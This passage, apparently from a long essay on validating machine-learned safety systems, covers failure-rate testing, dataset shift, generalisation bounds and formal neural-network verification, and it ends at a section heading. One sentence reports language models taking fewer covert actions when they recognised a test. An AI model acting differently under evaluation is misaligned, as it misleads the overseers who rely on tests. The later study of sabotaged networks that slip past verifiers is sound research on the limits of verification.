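This arithmetic does not depend on machine learning. Butler and Finelli applied it to conventional programs at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A deterministic program has a failure rate, just as a frozen detector has a miss rate, because nobody can predict when an input that triggers a fault will arrive.

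If a system must have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, one that only just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. If the system reads its sensors ten times a second, the probability of failure per reading can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

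Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with *reliability growth models*, which extrapolate from how quickly a program improves as people remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated that people would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, even if the trend continued that far.

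Butler and Finelli found that testing could be practical for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. This approach would be hard to apply to a model that reads chest scans, even though a computer can get through scans far faster than patients arrive. By the same formula, those 1.32 years contain some 417 million tests, and each needs a known correct answer. Checking an answer often takes longer than computing it, as Butler and Finelli point out, and checking for a tumour may require a biopsy.

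Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached similar conclusions about testing and growth models, and extended them to redundancy and good engineering practice. They concluded that even all this evidence combined would fall short of some real requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they reaffirmed this conclusion. Requirements had become stricter by then. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for an earlier plant. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this mainly shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that checked the results could be trusted.

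Readers have often thought they proposed a fixed limit on the reliability that tests can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They deny this and say the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Premise 4 of the argument against verification is therefore well supported at these rates, but it also applies to written programs. It distinguishes learned mappings from written programs only when combined with the earlier point about structure. Someone who has to trust a short program can supplement the tests by reading its code, covering its conditions or proving something about it, and nobody yet knows how to learn as much from reading a network.

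### Miles without a driver

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

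In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas. The cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or worse.

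The figures are good evidence that these cars injured fewer people in these cities, but not enough to tell whether the cars kill fewer, because deaths are too rare to support a claim after 56.7 million miles. Even if no one had died, the mileage would show only that the death rate was below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, which is nearly five times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

Mileage figures are for whole vehicles, which have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps and remote staff who can help. A pedestrian detector in such a car could miss a pedestrian in one image in ten without causing a crash, as long as another sensor or a later image made up for it. So the mileage is only weak evidence about the detector.

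A large enough fleet can eventually overcome the problem that Butler and Finelli described. A million privately owned cars running the same software around the clock would cover the 3 billion hours needed for SIL 4 in 125 days. But this evidence would come only after the software was in use, so the public would be taking part in the test.

### Tests drawn from somewhere else

The first assumption behind the rule of three over p is that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that image test sets are almost never random samples. Their makers choose the classes, decide how many images to include in each, and fill the quotas from search engines or their own photographs. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling and have long distrusted it. The paper cites an early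 study of Italian towns in which a sample chosen to match the country in some respects represented it poorly in others.

Goldman and Tsotsos make a weaker argument when they ask whether a billion images are enough if there are 10²⁰ possible images, since the sample would be such a tiny fraction of the total. For a random sample, that fraction hardly matters. Thirty thousand randomly drawn images support the same claim about 10²⁰ images as about 10⁹. The way people choose the images undermines the claim. Goldman and Tsotsos allow that some settings come close to random sampling. For example, a hospital could collect every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection would represent its future X-rays, but not another hospital's.

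In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues showed how sensitive a test score is to the choice of images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing classifiers did markedly worse on the new sets, losing 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet loss to a subtle bias. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by how often annotators agreed with the label, and noise in those estimates had let in harder images. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The classifiers thus generalize better than the first result suggested, but test scores look less reliable, since a selection flaw that careful experts had missed accounted for about eight points.

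Bigger changes of setting have bigger effects. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues released in 2021, includes a task of recognising tumours in images of lymph-node tissue. A standard model was right on about 93% of images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but on only about 70% from a different hospital. A perfect run on 30,000 images from the first hospitals would not have reliably predicted the model's accuracy at the other one.

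Testing a language model can itself be a change of setting that affects its behavior. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test.

### Tests that fail together

The second assumption is that the tests are independent. Suppose the 30,000 images are frames from 100 video clips, 300 from each, and the frames in each clip are so alike that the detector gets all of them right or all of them wrong. The team then has only 100 independent tests, and a perfect score limits the error rate to about 3% instead of 0.01%. Real frames vary a little, but an engineer who counts each frame as a separate test will still overstate the evidence.

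Shared causes of failure also weaken the case for redundancy. If two detectors each missed one pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million times, and a team could establish that with two modest tests. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low rates, since doing so would take as much testing as testing the combined system directly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested independence at higher rates in 1986, using programs that different people had written separately to the same requirements. Daniels and Tudor recount that the programs were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Two detectors trained on similar photographs with similar labels seem at least as likely to share mistakes.

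Wrong labels break a third assumption, since they can hide errors that the model and the annotators share. The last assumption is that nothing changes. Daniels and Tudor argue that a claim holds only for the version tested, and that testing must start again for any new version unless someone can show that the old evidence still applies. They compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing to one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has ten defects repaired. Neither has a known defect at the end, but they would expect only the second to fail again.

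It is particularly hard to show that old evidence still applies to a learned model after it changes. A programmer who changes the spoiler threshold can point to the lines that stayed the same, but retraining a detector on extra pictures of wheelchair users may alter every weight, and so may change its answer on any image. Waymo's cars drove their 56.7 million miles over several years of software releases, so the miles are better evidence about a series of systems and the company that maintained them than about the version on the road today.

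The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020. By the rule, its failure rate would be below about one in 11,700 hours, but it would fail the next day. Similarly, a detector that goes into service in spring may have a failure-free record until it first operates in snow.

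### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory tries to limit a model's error from its performance on the training data, without a separate test. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the typical form of such a *generalisation bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in a family H satisfies

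true error(h) ≤ training error(h) + f(H, D, δ),

where D is the training set. The extra term f is needed because training picks the model that fits the data well, so its training error is flattering. The more models there were to choose from, the more flattering it can be.

For a finite family and N independent examples, the standard calculation gives

f = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)),

where |H| is the number of models in the family. If the family has only one member, chosen before anyone saw the data, this is the certificate that Jin and colleagues attached to their mined rules. Now take all networks with a million weights of 32 bits each. There are 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With a million training images, f comes to about 3.3. The theory then guarantees that the true error is at most the training error plus 330 percentage points, which anyone could have said without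 it.

Researchers have found sharper bounds, for instance by showing that a trained network can be compressed and so effectively comes from a smaller family. Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that the best of these bounds still differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, though the bounds ranked models in roughly the right order. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published bounds in 2024 that are informative even for large language models, but still far from the rates that safety functions need. A separate test set gives a tighter bound much more simply.

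Even a tight bound would limit only the average error. If a fraction w of the inputs belongs to some group and the average error is e, the error within the group can be as high as e/w. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses 0.1% of all pedestrians could miss every wheelchair user. Dietterich adds that the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the system is used mostly on inputs that the training data covered poorly, the error on them can be arbitrarily large. The zero-failure bound has the same weaknesses, because p is also an average over one mix of inputs.

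### Charging errors to the failure budget

Safety engineers allow for components that sometimes fail by setting a tolerable rate of dangerous failures for the whole function and dividing it among the parts. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland propose giving the machine-learned model a share of that rate.

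Their example is a system that classifies objects as "left" or "right" from a single measurement x, by comparing it with a threshold z. The measurements for each class follow a normal distribution, and the dangerous error is to call a "left" object "right". If "left" objects have mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of this error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Nobody knows m and σ exactly, so the engineers estimate them from a sample and use the unfavourable end of a confidence interval for each. Each interval has a probability γ of not containing the true value. They therefore charge α + 2γ to the model.

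At SIL 1, a function that acts on demand may fail on up to 10% of demands. Braband and Schäbe allocate 5% to the hardware and 5% to the model, and split the model's share into α = 2.5% and γ = 1.25%. This is easy to achieve because the threshold has to lie only about two standard deviations from the pessimistic estimate of the mean.

At SIL 4 the total is 0.01%, so the same split would give α = 0.0025% and put the threshold about four standard deviations away. Few samples would contain a measurement that far out, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is normal. Braband and Schäbe admit that such an assumption needs justifying in practice, and call the example academic. A camera image has millions of measurements, and nobody knows the form of their joint distribution.

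Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, accept that tests will usually suffice only for low safety integrity levels such as SIL 1. For higher levels, they want an analysis based on a model of how the data arise. Such an analysis should be easier for sensor readings that obey known physics. Kaindl and Kramer propose a similar approach, but would count a generalisation bound against the system's tolerable hazard rate once the bounds are good enough.

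The main objection is that the budget was designed for random hardware failures, while a learned model's errors are systematic. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes DO-178C's warning that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as they do for random hardware failures. Daniels and Tudor agree, and think such statistics lead to overconfidence.

Ladkin and Bev Littlewood answer, much as Butler and Finelli had, that a program can fail systematically and still have a failure rate. This seems right, but the rate depends on the mix of inputs. If an operator moves a detector from Phoenix to a snowy city, its share of the budget changes even though the model is the same.

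Braband and Schäbe ask whether anyone may put a safety-critical system into service knowing that it errs on certain inputs, or whether the operator must exclude those inputs and similar ones, or demand a test without errors. They conclude that some errors will probably have to be tolerated. An error budget understates the problem with this because it treats all misses as interchangeable. A detector that misses one random pedestrian in 1,000 and another that misses every wheelchair user may use up the same amount of the budget.

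### Adding what is known beforehand

The zero-failure bound uses only test results, but engineers usually also know other things, such as how they built the system or how its predecessor performed. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, combines such knowledge with test results. It needs only one or two statements about the failure rate and assumes the worst about the rest, whereas ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the conservative method to road tests of automated vehicles in 2019.

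Suppose that, before testing, an assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants to support the weaker claim that it is at most p. The least favourable prior consistent with this puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad model is hardest to detect. After n tests without failure, the confidence in the claim is then at least

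θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If p is one in 10,000, ε is one in 100,000 and θ is 90%, about 8,300 tests without failure raise the confidence to 95%, whereas the simple bound requires 30,000. If θ is only 50%, the number rises to about 32,700, so a weak prior does not reduce the number of tests needed.

This is a sound reply to the claim that tests must supply all the evidence. It could also relax the rule that every update resets the count, if the old version's record justifies some confidence in the new one. But the strictest requirements would still take far too much testing. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁹. The system must still run for about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years, without failing. The initial 90% confidence also has to come from something other than tests, because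 it concerns a rate ten times lower than the one the tests are meant to establish.

For some programs, an assessor can start from the possibility that the program is perfect. Littlewood and Strigini observe that careful design and proof are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. An assessor could reasonably be 90% sure that a short, proved routine has no faults, and ε would then be zero. The best pedestrian detector in the study by Khoshkdahan and colleagues missed 8% of the people in front of it, so an assessor cannot start from the possibility that it is perfect.

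## What can be proved about a trained network

A trained neural network with frozen weights is a fixed mathematical function. It consists of multiplications, additions and simple steps such as max(0, z), which a computer can analyze even if nobody knows what any of the weights stands for. Researchers can therefore prove theorems about the network that hold for every input in a region, including inputs that no tester would have thought of.

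### The problem and a small case

Such a theorem concerns a network f, a region P of input vectors and a condition Q on the output. The task is to show that

f(x) satisfies Q for every x in P.

A verifier is a program that attempts this. It can prove the claim, find a counterexample (an x in P whose output violates Q), or stop without an answer. A verifier is *sound* if every claim it reports as proved is true, and *complete* if it can prove every true claim, given enough time.

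Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The claim is that y is never negative. Testing the network gives y = 0 at (1, 0) and y = 1 at (½, ½). These results fit the claim but don't prove it for the rest of the square.

The method of proof that needs the least computation is *bound propagation*, which Albarghouthi describes as running the network on an infinite set of inputs at once. In its simplest form, interval arithmetic, the verifier computes a lower and an upper bound for each step. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y these bounds allow is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the verifier can prove only that y ≥ −1.

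This bound is too loose because h₁ is 0 only at the input (0, 0), while h₂ is 1 only at (1, 0). Interval arithmetic does not track that both depend on the same inputs, so it combines the worst case of one with the worst case of the other.

A better version keeps track of the inputs by bounding each step with a straight line. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. For h₂, the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 is never below max(0, x₁ − x₂) in this region. Substituting both gives

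y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − ½ ≥ −½.

That halves the error but still doesn't prove the claim. The verifier can now split the problem into two cases, according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.

The two cases cover every input, so y is never negative. Most leading verifiers combine these methods in a procedure called *branch and bound*. They compute bounds, split a case where the bounds are too loose, and compute new bounds for each half.

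A verifier can also divide the input region instead of splitting on a neuron. If it divides the square into 10,000 small squares with sides of 0.01, interval arithmetic shows that y ≥ −0.01. Smaller squares bring this bound closer to 0, but it never reaches 0. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs divided equally finely give ten billion pieces, and an image has thousands of inputs.

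### Why the cost can grow exponentially

In the small network, only h₂ needed a split, since h₁ was active for every input in the region. If k neurons can each be active or inactive, a verifier may have to consider 2ᵏ cases. Each case is easy to solve because it involves only linear formulas, but 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases.

No ordering of the cases, however clever, is likely to remove this difficulty altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and nobody has found a method for NP-complete problems that is fast in every case. One way to see why verification belongs to this large family of problems is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The aim is to choose the variables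 so that every clause is true.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above then becomes the term

max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The network's inputs can also be fractions, so for each variable we add the term

max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1).

This is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive when a is between them. The sum of all the terms, y, is 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise, so the claim "y > 0 for every input between 0 and 1" is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution, which most computer scientists doubt any program can do.

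This result describes the worst case, and networks that people train for other purposes may be much easier to verify. In one respect they are even easier than ordinary programs. An ordinary program can contain loops that run for an unpredictable time, and Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A network of the kind above runs for a fixed number of steps, so a complete verifier always reaches an answer eventually, though it may take too long to be practical.

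### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks meant to replace the large tables of manoeuvres used in aircraft collision avoidance. The prototype of ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, had 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Earlier verifiers had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. A network with 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

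Reluplex avoids most of these cases by postponing the splits. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the value before the step max(0, z) and one for the value after it, and at first ignores the connection between them. The remaining constraints are linear, and a standard algorithm called simplex handles them well. Reluplex then repairs the neurons whose two values don't match, one at a time, and splits into cases only when the repairs keep failing.

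In the small network, Reluplex would look for an input with y < 0. It might start with x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives y = −1. But h₂ should be max(0, 0) = 0, and correcting it raises y to 0. If further attempts failed, Reluplex would split on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and find that the constraints contradict each other in both cases, so no counterexample exists. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many neurons.

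They proved, for instance, that the networks they checked always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. The system's designers had written such requirements themselves. The five inputs include distance, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write P in the terms she would use to describe the two aircraft.

The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some didn't finish. Later researchers turned them into a standard benchmark of 186 claims covering ten properties. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per claim. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the prototype networks violated the requirement in about a quarter of the cases.

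### What verifiers can do in 2026

Those results come from an annual competition that has run since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 13 verifiers and 24 benchmarks in the main track, compared with seven verifiers and 16 benchmarks the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A verifier called α,β-CROWN won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 claims, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of the benchmarks show how uneven the results are:

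| Networks | Weights | Claim | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys the engineers' rules | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the right class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photograph classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes leave the class the same | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes leave the class the same | 36 of 45 |
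| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small changes leave the class the same | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a large photograph classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels leave the class the same | 18 of 18 |

The 94% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since nearly a third of all claims concern the tiny sentence classifiers. We also can't read the lower figures as shares of all images. The benchmark for the 100-class photographs leaves out images that a simple method could already handle.

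The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the small transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every claim about it. Some of those claims allow only a single pixel to change, and in such a small region few neurons are likely to switch between active and inactive. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, also multiply values that both depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The benchmark's designers had already cut the transformers to two or three layers. Large language models have over a thousand times as many weights as VGG-16, so they are far outside the range of these results.

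The benchmark closest to a pedestrian detector uses a simplified version of YOLO. Its designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Each claim to be proved is that the network still detects the same object in at least one box, with enough confidence, after small changes to the image. The winner proved 66 of 72 such claims. This is progress, but car cameras produce images with several hundred times as many pixels.

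A verifier can also settle a claim by refuting it. The traffic-sign benchmark uses three images for each of three networks and allows every pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which gives 45 claims. The most accurate network correctly classifies 96% of German test signs. The winner found counterexamples to 36 of the claims, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

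Training a network with verification in mind helps, but at present a team that wants more provable robustness may have to accept more errors on ordinary images. Kaulen contributed six photograph classifiers that researchers had trained to be provably robust. One of them is right on 83.5% of its test photographs, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% that the answer is right and stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2 steps. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

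The verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers. Two researchers had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with no such answers.

Organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a proof, so they accept a proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. In the transformer benchmark, ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 claims, while the winner managed 123. ACT may be right, but wrong proofs would probably have escaped notice because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check,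 as one does for the sorting proof in Software Foundations.

### What robustness leaves out

Most image benchmarks concern robustness. For a classifier f, a photograph x₀ and a limit ε, the claim is

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each pixel value.

The proof covers far more images than anyone could test. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can change by up to two steps in either direction, it has five possible values, which gives up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variants of the photograph. A million tests would leave practically all of these unchecked, whereas one proof rules out an error in any of them.

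A stable output can still be wrong, so researchers usually also require f(x₀) to match the label. Only x₀ has a recorded correct answer, and researchers assume that the other images in the region share it.

That assumption is reasonable for most photographs, but it can fail where a detector matters most. Suppose x₀ shows an empty, unlit road, with every pixel at 0. A man in dark clothes standing there might reflect only enough light to raise some pixels to 1 or 2. The image with the man is within two steps of x₀, so a robust detector has to output "no pedestrian" for both. A detector sensitive enough to detect him would fail the robustness test.

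The regions are also small compared with the differences between real images. If the sun comes out or the car moves a metre, most pixel values change by more than two steps. One competition benchmark, MetaRoom, describes changes more physically, by computing how an indoor scene looks when the camera moves. The winner settled 99 of its 100 claims. But the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

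*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains why researchers settle for such regions. Ideally, a claim would cover exactly the inputs the network will receive, but in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically. Researchers usually use a small region around each training example instead. Even a proof for every region would not cover a new photograph unless it was almost identical to one in the training set.

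Because no useful classifier can be robust around every possible input, some researchers require robustness only where the network's confidence is high. A network can meet this weaker requirement, but its confidence is also learned and can be high even when its output is wrong.

Other properties are more informative for some tasks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe *equivalence*, the claim that two networks give nearly the same output for every input in a region. This could help with updates, because if a retrained detector were provably equivalent to the old one in some region, the old test results would still apply there. The competition's benchmarks also include claims about power grids, where Q limits how far a network's proposed settings may violate the grid's constraints, and about controllers that must keep a simulated aircraft stable. As with collision avoidance, the experts could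 write Q down because they knew what the output had to achieve.

### The arithmetic of the machine that runs the network

Mathematicians usually prove things about networks whose weights and values are real numbers. Computers use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. The standard 64-bit format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so the computer rounds it down to 2⁵³. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ then gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and this order can depend on the chip, the software library and the number of images processed together. On parallel hardware, it may vary from run to run.

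Verifiers do take rounding into account, but usually only to make sure that their own calculations give valid bounds on the real-number result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, asked whether those bounds also hold for the network as a computer runs it. To find out, they took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that detect how the computer performs its arithmetic. One of these neurons calculates

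1 + 1 + … + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³,

with 512 ones. From left to right the result is 512. If the computer starts with 2⁵³, it loses each 1 as it adds it, and the result is 0. Szász and colleagues connected the neuron so that a result of 0 makes the network give wrong answers. Other versions respond to a different order or to the precision of the numbers.

They built five such networks, two sensitive to precision and three to order. The precision-sensitive networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. One of the order-sensitive networks classified 0.11% correctly when a graphics chip processed one image at a time, and 98.11% when the same chip processed ten together. The network with the 512 ones showed no such failure in the eight settings they tried, because very few orders trigger it.

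Szász and colleagues then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, including parts of what is now α,β-CROWN. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-sensitive network, and four detected the next easiest, which the researchers attributed to luck. None detected the network with the 512 ones or the precision-sensitive network it was given. Those verifiers certified a network as robust even though it could give almost entirely wrong answers on a machine with a different precision.

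These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a proof about a normally trained network fails in practice. For most networks, rounding presumably changes the outputs very little and matters only when two answers are nearly tied. Such near-ties do occur, and the competition has a separate category for counterexamples that violate the property only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, because the same input can be a counterexample on one machine but not on another.

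If engineers know the precision and the exact order of additions on the target machine, one repair is to have the verifier follow the same order. Szász and colleagues prove that the verifier's bounds then hold for the actual output. This method doesn't work on hardware that changes the order unpredictably. Another repair is to use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. Adding them is exact as long as the total isn't too large, so the order no longer matters, and the remaining rounding error has a known limit.

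A cruder repair would allow for every order at once. A standard result of numerical analysis is that adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most roughly (n − 1)u times the sum of their sizes, where u is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. For a thousand numbers of about 1 each, that is around 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible. For the neuron with the 512 ones, it is about 1,026, so the result could be anywhere from −514 to 1,538. A verifier using this range could not rule out 0, so it could not certify the network. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact range over all orders is extremely hard. A wider range like this one is easy to calculate but will leave more true claims unproved.

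Ordinary numerical software has the same problem. Whether a person or a machine chose the formula, a proof about it for real numbers doesn't guarantee what a program will calculate with rounded ones. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported the following year that the battery's software counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact binary form. After 100 hours of operation, the calculated time was wrong by about a third of a second. The software used fixed-point numbers, which have a known limit on each rounding error, but that limit helps only if someone adds up the errors.

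Rounding is therefore no reason to treat learned mappings as a separate kind of thing. It is somewhat harder to deal with in a network, because a programmer can recognise a risky subtraction and rewrite it, while training sets a network's numbers and a software library often sets the order of operations. The sorting routine avoids the problem because it compares numbers without calculating new ones.

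### Which claim of correctness a proof supports

People may take "verified" to mean any of the three claims people make when they call a model correct. A sound verifier directly supports only one of them, that f has a stated property over a stated region of input vectors. Within that region, the result is as strong as a proof about a conventional program and much stronger than any number of tests.

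The proof assumes that the network has been implemented correctly. The verifier usually works on a copy of the network in a standard file format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the format has no precise mathematical definition. Its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in a single sentence. So engineers have to establish separately that the copy, the original and the program in the car all compute the same function, to within an error the proof allows.

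How much a proof establishes about the world depends on what the network's inputs represent. In collision avoidance, they are distances, angles and speeds. If the sensors measure these correctly and the network runs as assumed, a proof that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching rules out a dangerous real-world error. The proof still covers only part of the network's correctness, because the network could recommend a poor turn without breaking this rule.

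For a pedestrian detector, the corresponding rule would be that f(x) = "pedestrian" for every x in P, where P contains every image a camera could produce of a street with a pedestrian in it. A verifier cannot start checking this rule until someone specifies exactly which images P contains.

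## Whether a proof can reach from the input to the world

Nobody can write down every image a camera might produce of a street with a pedestrian in it. Yang and Rinard chose a world simple enough to specify every possible image: a straight road with painted lines, a black sky, and a camera whose position is given by two numbers. They trained a network to estimate the camera's position from its image and proved a limit on the network's error for every position in a stated range. Their result is the best counterexample to premise 5 of the argument against verification, that proofs about a network concern input vectors and not the world.

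### How Tiler works

Checking the network in a single state s is easy. One computes the image g(s), runs the network f on it, and compares the output with the correct answer λ(s). But the camera can move continuously, so there are infinitely many states. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, handles them in groups:

1. Divide the set of states S into small regions, called tiles, that together cover all of S.
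2. For each tile, find an interval [l, u] that contains the correct answer for every state in the tile.
3. Find a box of images that includes every image the camera could produce from the tile. The box gives each pixel a lowest and a highest brightness.
4. Use a verifier to find an interval [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Compare the two intervals. The error anywhere in the tile is at most

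e = max(u′ − l, u − l′).

Suppose the camera's true offset from the centreline is between 10 and 12 in one tile, and the network's output is between 9.5 and 12.8. The output can be too high by at most 12.8 − 10 = 2.8 and too low by at most 12 − 9.5 = 2.5, so the tile's error bound, e, is 2.8. The largest e over all the tiles bounds the error over the whole of S.

Step 4 is ordinary network verification, and step 3 connects it to the world. Each pixel shows the point where a line of sight from the camera meets the road. As the camera moves within a tile, this point sweeps over a patch of road. Brightness in this world depends only on the distance from the centreline, so Yang and Rinard need only the leftmost and rightmost points of the patch to bound the pixel's value. If the patch runs from bare road (brightness 0.3) onto the centreline (brightness 0.7), the pixel can have any value from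 0.3 to 0.7.

The resulting limits are valid but somewhat loose. A perfect network would output values between 10 and 12 for the tile above, but the formula would still give e = 2, because it doesn't match each output with the state that produced it. The box also contains images that the camera never takes. When the camera shifts sideways, a pixel at one edge of the centreline gets darker while a pixel at the other edge gets brighter, but the box allows both to be bright at once. Smaller tiles reduce both problems but usually take longer to check.

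### The results for the road

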